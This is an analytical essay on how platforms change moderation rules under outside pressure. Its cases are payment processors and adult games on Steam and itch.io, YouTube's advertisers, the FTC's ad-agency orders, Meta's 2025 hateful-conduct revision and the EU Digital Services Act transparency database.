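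The emails and the letter made much the same complaint, so the payment companies probably responded more to publicity than to anything new they learned about the games, though they may have needed six weeks to look into the complaint. The letter was a poor guide to what the stores should remove. The Independent noticed that it sometimes objected to games that "endorsed" sexual violence and sometimes to games that "featured" it, and the second description would cover a game made to condemn such violence.

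Valve said that if it lost its payment methods, customers couldn't buy its other games. 404 Media's *Steam bends to payment processors on porn games* reported that Valve notified the affected developers and gave them credit towards publishing another game. Valve also added a fifteenth item to the list in its *Onboarding* page of what developers shouldn't publish. The item covers content that "may violate" the standards of Steam's payment processors, card networks, banks or internet network providers, and mentions "certain kinds of adult only content". PC Gamer's *Steam's got a new rule* could date the item only to some time after 14 April, when a copy of the page without it was archived.

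About a week after Valve acted, itch.io hid all its adult games from browsing and search. Its notice, *Update on NSFW content* (2025), apologized for the lack of warning and said the company had to act urgently to keep its ability to take payments. Anyone can publish on itch.io without prior approval, and there were over two million pages to check. The company did not trust users' tags to identify the games at issue, although Collective Shout had relied on such tags for its count, so it hid all the adult games first and reviewed them afterwards. Customers kept access to games they had bought. The developer Robert Yang learned from social media that his game *Radiator 2* had disappeared from search.

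### Valve, itch.io and Mastercard on who required the removals

On 1 August Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025). It said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on any game site, and that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network".

Valve replied the same day, in a statement published in Kotaku's *Mastercard denies pressuring Steam to censor NSFW games* (2025). Valve said it had asked to speak to Mastercard directly, but Mastercard communicated only with the payment processors and their banks, and the processors relayed the message. Valve told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to try to distribute any legal game. They rejected that policy, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the possible harm to Mastercard's brand.

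These accounts can both be true. A processor could fear breaking Mastercard's rule even if Mastercard had never looked at the games, because violations can lead to fines, audits or the loss of service. But "all lawful purchases" is hard to reconcile with the rule, which bars illegal transactions and also any that "in the sole discretion of the Corporation" may damage Mastercard's goodwill. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* points out that the removed games were legal in the United States, whatever their status elsewhere.

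Itch.io named different companies, its payment processors Stripe and PayPal. It was waiting for decisions from both and had meanwhile stopped taking Stripe payments for adult content. Stripe had told itch.io that it could not support content designed for sexual gratification, a far broader category than the rape and incest games Collective Shout had campaigned against. Stripe attributed the limit to its banking partners, according to GamesMarket's *Content Control by Credit Card*. A developer who wanted to appeal would have had to trace the rule from the store through Stripe to unnamed banks.

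Valve kept its new rule, but on 31 July itch.io began listing free adult games again if their developers turned off payments. It promised to bring back paid ones slowly while it talked to payment processors.

### A rule that can change without an edit

Developers can read some of the standards that Valve's rule refers them to, although critics usually object that they can't. Mastercard publishes its rulebook, and Rule 5.12.7 gives examples of what it forbids, including images of nonconsensual sexual behavior, so the developer of a game like *No Mercy* could have anticipated a problem. But incest isn't among the examples, and the rule ends with a clause covering any other material that Mastercard "deems unacceptable", without explaining how Mastercard will decide. The standards of the banks and network providers are even harder to find, and Valve did not respond when 404 Media asked where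 developers could look.

Valve had the authority to adopt the rule, and nobody has called its stated reason a pretext. But that authority and reason apply only to Valve's decision to follow outsiders' standards. If a bank decides next year that horror games also damage its reputation, Valve may have to remove a horror game that it approves today. Someone comparing Valve's rules from the two years would find the same text and might suspect that Valve's judgment had drifted. The change would have come from someone at the bank, perhaps for a good reason, but Valve's records would show neither the person nor the reason.

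Governments have a partial remedy for this. US federal agencies often adopt private technical standards, such as fire codes, but they have to name a particular edition, so a later revision has no legal force until the agency adopts it. Valve could similarly refer to a dated version of Mastercard's rules, though this wouldn't help much with a clause that lets Mastercard use its own discretion.

Itch.io had relied on outside standards for longer. Its terms had always required anyone selling content to obey the payment processors' policies, so the hidden games may already have broken its written rules. The company only began enforcing those rules in July. In its notice, the company called the old wording vague. It then added a list of prohibited themes, though it conceded that many of the items were debatable. The list is still an improvement, because a developer can see which theme is in dispute.

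Some of Steam's later decisions were less well documented. Gamewave's *Steam bannit les jeux adultes de l'accès anticipé, une décision qui divise* reports that Valve, without announcing a policy, began refusing adult games for early access, a program for selling games still in development. The developer of one such game, *Heavy Hearts*, received a message that Steam could not support early access for a game with mature themes. Gamewave suspects that payment companies feared what developers might add later. That would be a sensible concern, but Valve gave no explanation.

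### YouTube and the withdrawal of advertisers in 2017

In early 2017 *The Times* of London reported that advertisements for well-known brands were running beside extremist videos on YouTube. The British government and the UK arm of the advertising agency Havas suspended their advertising in March, and large American companies such as AT&T followed. Google, which owns YouTube, promised to keep advertisements away from hateful material and to give advertisers more control. In April YouTube stopped placing advertisements on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. In June it published more detailed guidelines on which videos could earn advertising money, and in January 2018 it raised the threshold for channels to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year.

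These rules governed advertising income, and a video that lost its advertisements stayed online. An advertiser's wishes are relevant to where its advertisements should run, so YouTube had a good reason to separate car commercials from extremist sermons even if it hadn't cared about the lost revenue. The advertisers' withdrawal was therefore partly evidence about what the advertising rule should be. It was weaker evidence for the size thresholds, which also took income from small gardening channels. YouTube could defend the thresholds only as a quick way to keep out channels it hadn't had time to check.

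Steam's case is different because Valve stood to lose sales across its whole store, including thousands of games that nobody had complained about. The size of that loss had no bearing on whether the disputed games were harmful. Valve had also told the processors that it wanted to keep selling legal games, and it gave way after they refused. This is unusually direct evidence that Valve changed its rule without changing its mind.

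Decisions about money and publication aren't always this separate. Google also promised in 2017 to reconsider which videos YouTube should host at all, so a dispute about advertisements spread to publication. Itch.io's arrangement for free games resembles YouTube's, since the games are public but earn nothing. That does little to help people who make games for a living. The developer of *Heavy Hearts* had made about half of the game's sales on itch.io.

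### May a business listen to its customers?

Caitlin Roper, Collective Shout's campaigns manager, told TweakTown that losing access to rape games on popular platforms is "a minor inconvenience, not a violation of a person's rights", and that payment companies may decide what they support. Much of this is right, since nobody is obliged to sell a particular game, and customers may complain about what a company sells or shop elsewhere. Commercial pressure can be legitimate. Black residents of a Mississippi county boycotted white merchants, for example, and the US Supreme Court held in 1982 that the First Amendment protected their peaceful boycott.

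The argument is weaker when the company under pressure has no alternative. YouTube could lose AT&T and still have thousands of advertisers, whereas a store that cannot take card payments has hardly any customers. In its notice, itch.io admitted to a "limited ability to 'push back'" and warned that losing PayPal would stop it from paying many creators, including those who had never made an adult game. A payment company that refused only the disputed sales would be exercising the freedom Roper describes. By threatening the rest of the store's sales, it also gains influence over what the store may give away for free.

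Opponents of the removals soon copied the method, phoning payment companies in large numbers. Kotaku suggested this might have helped bring back itch.io's free games. If so, the result depended partly on which side made more calls, and call volume is poor evidence of whether a game does harm.

Itch.io may still have been right to give in. It was a small company with many creators to pay, and it had good reason to protect them as a group, even if that meant treating some of them unfairly. But it acted under duress, so its decision doesn't show what it thought of the games it hid.

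### The Federal Trade Commission and the advertising boycotts

Governments can also intervene in these disputes on behalf of boycotted sites. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law and reviews large mergers. In June 2025 it proposed to let the advertising company Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion, on unusual conditions. The merger would combine the country's third- and fourth-largest buyers of advertising space, and the FTC alleged that agencies had already coordinated refusals to advertise on certain sites.

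According to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), for ten years Omnicom may not steer clients' money towards or away from publishers because of the publishers' politics, refuse a client's request to advertise with a publisher for that reason, or turn away clients because of the clients' views. It also may not use exclusion lists that sort publishers by viewpoint. Clients may still draw up their own lists, and Omnicom may apply them.

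The best argument for the order is that an agency that boycotts a popular site alone may lose clients to a rival that still buys space there, so it has a reason to check that its clients really want the boycott. If all the agencies agree to boycott together, none of them runs that risk. This argument applies only to agreements between competitors, so AT&T would still have been free to leave YouTube on its own in 2017.

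Besides agreements, the order restricts what Omnicom may do on its own. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* reports that the final version, from September 2025, extended "viewpoints" to include views about whether news reporting is true. The FTC has in effect treated some judgments about evidence as political, so an agency that decides on its own to avoid a site because it prints false stories may now be breaking the order, even if the agency checked the stories carefully.

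The FTC also had leverage, because Omnicom needed its approval to complete the merger. As with Facebook's rule on the origin of COVID-19, Omnicom had a reason to agree that didn't depend on the merits, so its agreement is weak evidence that any illegal boycott took place. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson took no position on whether the industry's main brand-safety group had broken the law, and acknowledged that winning a ruling in court could take years. The advocacy group Public Knowledge complained that the order ignored likelier harms from the merger. Other critics, mentioned in Broadband Breakfast's *FTC and Eight States Settle With Ad Agencies Over Alleged Boycotts* (2026), argue that advertisers and their agents have a free-speech right to choose where they advertise.

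In April 2026 the FTC and eight Republican-led states accused three more agencies, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, of agreeing since 2018 on a common "brand safety floor", a minimum standard for the sites where they would place ads. The agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to CNA's *Big ad agencies settle US FTC probe into alleged boycott*. Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites* notes that the FTC had only two of its usual five commissioners and one was recused, so Ferguson alone voted for the complaint. Havas, whose British arm had been among the first to leave YouTube in 2017, accepted a similar order in June, after which all six of the largest agencies were under such orders.

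In March 2026, Ferguson wrote to the heads of Mastercard, Visa, PayPal and Stripe, warning them not to deny service to people for their political or religious views. He threatened enforcement and cited public reports that PayPal and Stripe had refused customers on such grounds, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC sends debanking letters to PayPal, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard* (2026). He also told Mastercard not to tolerate unlawful refusals by the firms that process payments on its network. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* notes that the pressure had reached Valve in much this way, but calls it unlikely that Ferguson had adult games in mind. The executive order he relied on may cover more than his letters do, since Consumer Finance Monitor describes it as also protecting customers in lawful industries. Valve's fifteenth rule was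 still on its website that month.

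## Meta's January 2025 revision of its hateful conduct rules

On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Donald Trump returned to office, Mark Zuckerberg announced looser speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. He had written to Congress about government pressure a few months earlier. Critics accused him of bowing to the next administration. The Oversight Board then judged several posts from 2024 under both the old and new rules, so outsiders can check whether the revision changed the verdicts in those cases.

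### The new text

Meta renamed its Hate Speech policy the Hateful Conduct policy. The policy still bans "direct attacks" on people because of characteristics such as race, sex and gender identity, and still sorts them into tiers, with the worst in Tier 1. But Meta deleted a Tier 1 rule against "statements denying existence", which had covered claims that a protected group does not or should not exist. It also moved accusations of lesser crimes from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Meta protects migrants only against Tier 1 attacks, so the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) points out that users may now assert that most migrants are thieves.

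Meta also widened the exceptions. It had banned calls to exclude people from spaces and services because of their gender identity, and the only published exception was for health and support groups. The new exception covers "spaces commonly limited by sex or gender", such as restrooms, sports leagues and certain schools. Another exception allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Ortutay (2025) reports in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* that Meta also cut a sentence from the policy's rationale that warned that hate speech "in some cases may promote offline violence".

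Comparing the old and new texts of such a revision can easily mislead. Schneider (2025) compared them in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, and listed comparisons of Black people to farm equipment among the things Meta now allowed. But The Independent noticed that Meta had put that ban back under a different bullet point. It also pointed out that the public text only summarizes the far more detailed rules moderators follow, so a deletion doesn't prove that moderators will start leaving posts up.

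### Mistakes and mainstream discourse

*Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship". He openly called the new approach a trade-off in which Meta would catch less "bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

Even Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, a hostile article, concedes that Meta's automated systems made too many mistakes. Its writer had once shared a tweet that the systems misclassified as support for Al Qaeda. The digital-rights group EFF noted that some errors had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

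But the mistakes mainly support a different change Meta made that day, which was to have its automated filters look only for illegal content and severe violations, and leave lesser ones until a user reported them. The rules already allowed the posts that were removed by mistake, so Meta could fix the problem without allowing anything new. Simpler rules do produce fewer errors, but an exception for certain insults about certain groups doesn't obviously make the rules simpler.

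Meta's other reason does concern the content of the rules. Zuckerberg said the restrictions on topics like immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse", and Meta argued that people should be able to post what they can say on television or in Congress. This is a good argument for the bathroom and sports exceptions. If legislators are debating who may use which bathroom, a company that removes posts supporting one answer removes one side of the debate. But the argument is a poor one for the mental illness exception, because people can defend any bathroom law without calling transgender people ill.

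The argument also depends heavily on the United States. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) found that the new hate rules would apply worldwide immediately, while other major changes announced that day would begin with American users. According to the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, 95 percent of the people who use Meta's services live outside the United States. A US election is weak evidence of what counts as mainstream in other countries, such as Poland.

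### Six weeks and a dozen advisers

Meta normally takes months to change such a policy and invites employees, civic leaders and others to comment. Isaac, Frenkel and Conger report in *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s Sprint to Remake Meta for the Trump Era* that this time Zuckerberg used a team of no more than a dozen close advisers and finished in about six weeks. They write that he had decided on sweeping changes after visiting Trump at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, around Thanksgiving. Meta confirmed that the two men had dined together (Fortune, 2024), and it later gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

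Zuckerberg had reason to fear Trump. In a book published before the election, Trump wrote that Zuckerberg would "spend the rest of his life in prison" if he did "anything illegal this time", as Fortune (2024) reported. A few weeks before the announcement, the incoming head of the Federal Communications Commission had accused Meta of taking part in a "censorship cartel" and raised the possibility of a government review, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The government was also suing Meta under antitrust law.

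Isaac and Schleifer report that Meta executives told Trump officials about the policy change in advance. The executives didn't tell the Oversight Board about the new hate rules. Its co-chair, the law professor Michael McConnell, said the revision of those rules came as a surprise. Hetzner (2025), in *Meta’s oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to relax hate speech*, quotes him as saying that the timing "certainly looks like this is buckling to political pressure". He was speaking for himself on that point, not for the Board.

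On the day of the announcement, a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's past threats. "Probably," Trump replied, without objecting to the word "threats", according to The New Republic's *Trump Gloats Meta Changed Rules Because Zuckerberg Is Scared of Him*. His reply is only weak evidence that pressure changed the hateful conduct rules, because the question covered all the changes Meta announced, including the end of fact-checking, and Trump had an interest in claiming credit for them. He also couldn't know what Zuckerberg was thinking, unlike the Facebook employees who blamed pressure for the company's laboratory-origin rule in 2021.

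Joel Kaplan, Meta's new policy chief, denied that anyone else was behind Zuckerberg's decisions. A company that had given in to pressure would say the same, but the denial has some support from a 2019 speech in which Zuckerberg had already said that he didn't want Facebook to be an arbiter of speech. More than a dozen current and former employees, executives and advisers told Isaac and colleagues that the shift served both to position Meta for Trump's Washington and to express Zuckerberg's own views.

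The date of the change doesn't show which of these motives was behind it. Zuckerberg had also resented pressure from Joe Biden's administration to remove more content, and Trump's victory meant this pressure would end in January. Someone who had wanted looser rules for years and finally felt free to adopt them would have acted that winter, and so would someone scared of the new president.

### Two videos under two sets of rules

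The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), published on 23 April, concerned two videos posted in 2024 by the same influential account. One shows a woman confronting a transgender woman in a university's women's bathroom. The caption calls the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and asks why "this" is tolerated. The other shows a transgender girl winning a state championship race. Its caption names her, although she was a minor, and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". Users reported both posts, and Meta left them up.

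The whole Board agreed that neither post broke the new Hateful Conduct policy, but it split over the old one. The majority thought that denying a group's existence required a categorical statement, such as that nobody is transgender. In its view, the captions rejected the gender of two individuals, which might be rude but was not a categorical denial. The minority thought that calling someone a male who "thinks" he is female, with no qualification, treats all transgender identity as a delusion. It cited earlier decisions where the Board had found hate speech in indirect statements.

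They split the same way over calls for exclusion. The majority noted that the woman filming never told the other woman to leave and only asked, "Do you think that's OK?" The minority thought the captions and the context made the demand that she leave obvious.

Meta's bullying and harassment policy, which it didn't revise in January, bans misgendering (referring to someone as the wrong gender), but a private adult has to report the post herself. The woman in the bathroom hadn't, so Board members agreed that the post about her didn't violate this policy. Minors don't need to report such posts themselves unless they are "voluntary public figures". Meta put the athlete in that category because she had spoken to a school newspaper a year before the race. Board members agreed that this was not enough, but the majority still considered her a voluntary public figure because she had chosen to compete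 at a high-profile event. The minority thought that running in a race didn't mean a child was seeking fame.

So the majority rejected Meta's reason but upheld its decision. A US court that rejected a federal agency's reason would normally have sent the decision back to the agency, but the Board can supply its own reasons.

| Post | Majority, old rules | Majority, new rules | Minority, old rules | Minority, new rules |
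|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom video | Keep | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Race video | Keep | Keep | Remove | Remove, under the unchanged bullying policy |

The table covers only Meta's own rules. The minority also thought international human rights standards required Meta to remove both posts, whatever its rules allowed, because the posts contributed to an imminent risk of discrimination or violence. The majority saw no such risk and thought a debate of this kind needed a high threshold for removal. Tech Policy Press' *Meta’s Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* objects that the majority ignored research about the account that posted the videos.

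The majority prevailed, so the revision changed no outcome. In the minority's view, however, it changed what Meta's rules required for the bathroom video. Whether a new text changes a verdict can therefore depend on how the evaluator read the old one, and a replay with only one evaluator would not show this.

The Oversight Board decided eleven cases that day and reported that the January changes affected none of the outcomes. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because Meta had already decided to keep both videos under the old rules and told the Board it would have kept them as newsworthy even if they had broken a rule. The Board had also chosen the videos in August 2024, so it can't have picked them to test the new text.

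Other posts would have been a better test. Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* published leaked guidance for moderators that lists, among allowed posts, the claim that transgender people "are not a real thing". Even the majority said the old rule covered categorical statements of this kind. In one of the migration cases, a German post called immigrants "gang rape specialists", and the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove it under a rule on serious crimes that hadn't changed. If the post had called immigrants thieves instead, the outcome would probably have depended on the revision.

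### Exceptions that users could not read

Before January 2025, Meta's published policy implied that the company removed calls to keep transgender women out of women's sports, but its moderators had unpublished instructions to leave them up. The Oversight Board describes a second unpublished exception, for calls to exclude people from bathrooms, which applied only after a moderator had escalated the post to an internal team.

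| Call to exclude transgender people from | Published rule before | Guidance to moderators before | Both since 7 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | Banned | Allow | Allowed |
| Bathrooms | Banned | Allow only on escalation | Allowed |
| Health and support groups | Allowed | Allow | Allowed |

For sports, then, the revision made public an exception that Meta's private guidance already contained. Critics who counted it as a new permission could not have known this, because they had only the public text.

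The bathroom exception was a real change as well as a disclosure. Previously, ordinary moderators were not supposed to approve on their own a plain call to bar transgender women from a bathroom. Now all moderators have instructions to leave such posts up. Even if the internal team had allowed every post it saw, moderators would probably have removed some without escalating them. The size of the change depends on how often they escalated, which isn't in the decision.

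The Board generally welcomed the disclosure, which counts in Meta's favor. The policy had promised transgender users more protection than they got, and this mismatch between text and practice violated Fuller's requirement of congruence.

Meta still relies on unpublished guidance, as Platformer's leak shows. The Oversight Board found another example in the migration cases. Tier 1 covers attacks on more than half of a group, and moderators have unpublished instructions to leave a post up if it is unclear whether it targets that many. An auditor who compared only Meta's public texts from before and after 7 January would report a change about sports that never reached the moderators, and would miss any changes to the private instructions.

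### New rules for old posts

The Oversight Board notes that Meta applies updated policies "to all content present on the platform, regardless of when it was posted", so the Board judged the two videos under both the rules in force when they were posted and the revised rules.

Meta has a reasonable defense for applying its current rules to old posts, though this sounds like the retroactive law that Fuller warned against. A 2024 post that remains online is still reaching people, so Meta is deciding what to show them today. If it judged every post by the rules in force when it was posted, moderators would need to remember years of old rules, and two identical posts could get opposite verdicts because one was a week older.

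The defense justifies removing or keeping a post, but not penalizing its author if Meta allowed the post at the time. A looser rule doesn't create that problem for authors, but the people they wrote about can lose protection against a post that is already online. The practice also covers only content that is still online. If Meta removed a post on 6 January for denying that a group exists, and missed an identical one, the second post became allowed the next day while the first stayed down, unless Meta chose to restore it. Courts try to avoid this kind of luck by applying a new ruling to every case that is still open.

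### The risk assessment

The Oversight Board criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Under United Nations principles that Meta has endorsed, a company should check how an important policy change might harm people's rights. The Board said Meta would ordinarily do this through an internal policy forum that consults the people affected. It complained that Meta had published nothing about what checks, if any, the company had made this time.

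Meta replied on 20 June 2025. On its page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), which it updates as the case proceeds, the company wrote that it had "assessed the risks of the changes" before 7 January and had considered safeguards such as its other policies and user reports.

Both statements can be true, since the Board complained about what Meta had published and Meta described what it had done. But the reply includes no document, date or finding, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta did a serious study or had a short conversation. The safeguards in the reply are also weak. Reporting a post achieves little if Meta has deleted the rule against it. The bullying policy offered some protection, but in the bathroom case, nine people other than the woman in the video reported the caption, and Meta told the Board that it would have broken the ban on misgendering only if she had reported it herself.

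### Recommendations and measurements up to 2026

The Oversight Board made four nonbinding recommendations. It asked Meta to identify and reduce the revision's harms to LGBTQ+ people, with a progress report every six months, and to let people authorize someone they trust to report bullying for them. When many users report the same post, it wanted Meta to review the report most likely to come from the target. It also asked Meta to replace the word "transgenderism" in the new policy with "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation", because the Board thought "transgenderism" implied that being transgender is an ideology.

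Meta marked all four recommendations as "assessing feasibility". On the disputed word, it wrote that clarity may sometimes require language that some people find offensive, and that it planned to gather feedback from various stakeholders. The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning* says that Meta was still assessing the change in its report of 19 March 2026. Slow answers are fairly normal for Meta. Its appendix on the Board's recommendations for the second half of 2025 lists 34 policy recommendations as in progress and six as complete. Even so, Meta needed more than nine months and a consultation to consider replacing one word, though it had rewritten the whole policy in about six weeks without its usual consultation.

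The evidence about the revision's effects is thin and comes mostly from its opponents. GLAAD, an LGBTQ+ advocacy group, found in June 2025 that users encountered more anti-LGBTQ+ content on Facebook after the change, according to The Advocate. An increase would be expected under rules that allow more such content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned that enforcement could stop in 97 percent of key policy areas, including hate speech and bullying, but this was a projection based on Meta's announcement.

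Meta said in January 2025 that it would publish statistics on its moderation mistakes, SiliconANGLE reported. These figures can show whether Meta applies its current rules more accurately, but they are a poor guide to whether the revision was right. If Meta removed 100 posts that denied a group's existence, every removal would be correct under the old rule and a mistake under the new one. The measured amount of hateful content can also fall because Meta no longer counts some of it. A fair comparison would judge a sample of posts from before and after the revision by the same standard. It would also have to separate the effects of the new rules from those of the reduced use of filters and of the more advanced AI systems that Meta was beginning to deploy for enforcement, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

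### Scoring the revision

Meta does fairly well on advance documentation. It published a dated text with a log of the edits, so anyone could check what it had added and deleted. But the text took effect the day it appeared, and Platformer reports that the employees and contractors who enforce it began to learn what it meant in practice only two days later.

In judging Meta's stated reasons, defenders can point out that Zuckerberg acknowledged the downside of his decision, which executives seldom do. Critics can point to the exception for allegations of mental illness, which Meta justified partly by the "common non-serious usage of words like 'weird.'" That would be a good reason to allow "Boys are weird", one of the examples in the leaked guidance. But the same guidance allows a post that calls transgender people mentally ill, which is not non-serious usage of that kind. Meta's reasons therefore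 give this part of the revision poor support, although they support some other parts well.

The revision passes the test of prospective application, at least for people who post, because it mostly lifted restrictions and punished nobody for an earlier post. But the people those restrictions had protected got no warning that their protection was about to end.

Nobody seriously disputes that Zuckerberg had the authority to change the rules. But he bypassed the company's usual procedure, which matters if proper authority depends on how a decision is made as well as who makes it. The procedure was never much of a limit on him, though, because he can apparently waive it whenever he likes.

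Whether Meta responded to evidence rather than pressure is the hardest criterion to score. The free-speech group FIRE said the changes to Meta's moderation closely matched recommendations in its own 2024 report, so people with no antitrust case to worry about had reached similar conclusions on the merits. EFF at first welcomed the promise of fewer automated mistakes, and said it supports moves towards free expression whatever the political motive. It became much more critical after it examined the hate rules. EFF wrote that if the standard really was what people can say on television or in Congress, Meta was applying it very selectively, above all by allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. It concluded that Meta seemed more interested in appeasing the new administration than in free expression as a principle. Some Republicans were suspicious too, including Senator Marsha Blackburn, who called Meta's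 change "a ploy to avoid being regulated".

EFF's argument is the best one against Meta because it relies on the text rather than guesses about what Zuckerberg and Trump said over dinner. If Meta had been acting on a general concern for free speech, it would probably have loosened the rules more evenly. But Americans were arguing most about gender and immigration, so a sincere attempt to make room for political debate might also have started there. Pressure very likely affected the speed and timing of the revision, and probably the choice of exceptions. The public evidence is weaker than for the laboratory-origin rule, since no internal emails about the January decision have come out. Zuckerberg may well have wanted most of these changes anyway.

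## The European Union's duty to announce rule changes and give reasons

Meta's January 2025 revision applied worldwide, so in the European Union it came under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that turns some of the five criteria into legal duties. The Act covers many kinds of online services and adds duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform must publish its moderation rules, inform users of significant changes, give reasons to anyone whose post or account it restricts, and send those reasons to a public database. The Act does not require a platform to explain why it changed a rule.

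### What the three articles require

Article 14 requires a company's terms to describe, in clear and unambiguous language, its restrictions on what users post and the "policies, procedures, measures and tools" it uses to moderate. The company must inform users of any significant change to these terms. When it applies and enforces its restrictions, it must be diligent, objective and proportionate, and pay due regard to users' rights, including freedom of expression.

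The adopted text of the Digital Services Act, published by the Council of the EU, doesn't define a significant change or set a notice period, so a company could arguably announce a new rule on the day it takes effect. Article 14 also doesn't stop a company from applying a new rule to old posts. Inside Privacy's *Digital Services Act's Impact on Terms of Service* calls the duty to announce changes less burdensome than the equivalent duty in EU consumer law. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act does not address the consequences of breaching Article 14, though consumer law may free users from an unclear term.

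The duty of fair application could be the most powerful part. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* argues that it could, in principle, bring fundamental rights into disputes between users and private platforms. But the duty concerns how a company applies and enforces its restrictions, so a platform that adopted a bad rule because someone threatened it, and then enforced the rule evenly, might well comply.

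Article 17 requires a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when a company removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments, or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must identify the rule and explain why the post broke it, but the company doesn't have to mention that the rule is new, even if the same post was acceptable last month. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. She can also go to court, or to an independent dispute body whose decisions don't bind either side.

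Article 24(5) requires platforms to send these statements to the European Commission, the EU's executive, for a public database. Small companies are generally exempt. The database opened in September 2023 with the largest platforms, and others joined in February 2024.

### One removal in the database

Suppose a platform tightens its medical rule on 1 March. On 10 March it removes a post from 15 January that claims a herbal supplement stops migraines. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists what the platform has to submit. These are the main fields:

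| Field | Required? | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Type of restriction | Yes | Post removed |
| Legal or contractual ground | Yes | Breach of the platform's terms |
| Rule relied on | Yes | "Medical misinformation" |
| Why the post broke the rule | Yes | "Unsupported health claim" |
| Link to the terms | Not for a breach of terms | Blank |
| Category | Yes | Other violation of terms |
| More specific keyword | No | "Risk for public health", or blank |
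| Date posted | Yes | 15 January |
| Date the restriction began | Yes | 10 March |
| What prompted the decision | Yes | The platform's own initiative |
| Use of automation | Yes | Automatic detection, partly automated decision |

The platform also has to describe the facts it relied on, the type of content and the countries where the restriction applies. No field records which version of the terms it used. An outsider can find that most easily in a second Commission database, which stores dated versions of large platforms' terms. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, retrieved 480 documents from it.

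With both databases, an outsider can count medical removals per day before and after 1 March. If mistaken removals are rare, the count is roughly the number of medical posts, times the share the rule forbids, times the share of those the platform catches. A new rule changes the share forbidden, but the database gives only the count of removals. If removals go from 200 a day to 400, the rule may have become stricter, people may be posting twice as much about supplements, or the platform may have bought a better detector.

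Some of the other fields help here. A jump in automatic detection would suggest new software, and a jump in notices from users would suggest a campaign. Removals at a rival platform that kept its old rule would show whether the topic had become more popular.

The two dates also allow a rough check on whether the platform applies its new rule only to later posts. If most of the posts removed in March date from before the change, the platform is probably applying the new rule to earlier posts. It may also be clearing a backlog of posts that already broke the old rule, and only a specific explanation could rule that out.

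A loosened rule is harder to see, because posts that a platform leaves up never enter the database. The database also omits the posts themselves, because platforms may not submit personal data, so nobody can use it to judge the same posts again. Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate. To assess accuracy, outsiders would need to know what share of removed posts broke a rule and what share of rule-breaking posts the platform removed.

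An outsider who tries this should download the full daily files, because the European Commission leaves the longer explanations out of its "light" versions. Keeping a copy would also be wise, because the Commission warns in its *General FAQ* that its routine consistency checks might affect the database's contents.

The categories changed on 1 July 2025. "Scope of platform service" became "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and the separate category for pornography disappeared. A graph that spans that date may show a jump in one type of removal even if no platform changed its rules or behavior.

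### What researchers found in the statements

*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) is the best test so far of whether outsiders can explain a surge in removals. The researchers looked for effects of the June 2024 European elections in 1.58 billion statements that eight large social media platforms submitted for March to October 2024. They found no general shift in moderation around the vote, so they examined five sudden spikes.

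The researchers could confidently connect only one spike to the elections. On 11 September LinkedIn acted against a batch of comments, mostly about 45 days old, and labeled them with the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections. A Pinterest spike about graphic violence appeared unrelated, and the other three were unclear. TikTok, for example, suspended many accounts on 10 May, but its statements gave only generic grounds. The researchers were looking for the effects of elections, not of new rules, but statements this vague would also hide a new rule.

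On average, the platforms used the catch-all category for 42.7 percent of statements in the database's first 100 days and 41.0 percent in the last 100 days of the study. The two periods contained 353 million and 573 million statements. The average changed little, but YouTube and Snapchat used the category much less in the later period, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more.

Ranucci and colleagues cite a much higher estimate, from *Automated Transparency* (2024), that over 99.8 percent of statements cite a breach of the platform's terms rather than of a law. They sometimes treat this as the share of statements with catch-all labels, but a statement can rely on the terms and still name a precise category such as self-harm. The figure is better evidence of how much moderation depends on companies' own rules, and therefore on changes to them. It doesn't show that nearly all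 the removed posts were legal, since a platform may find its own terms easier to cite than the laws of 27 countries.

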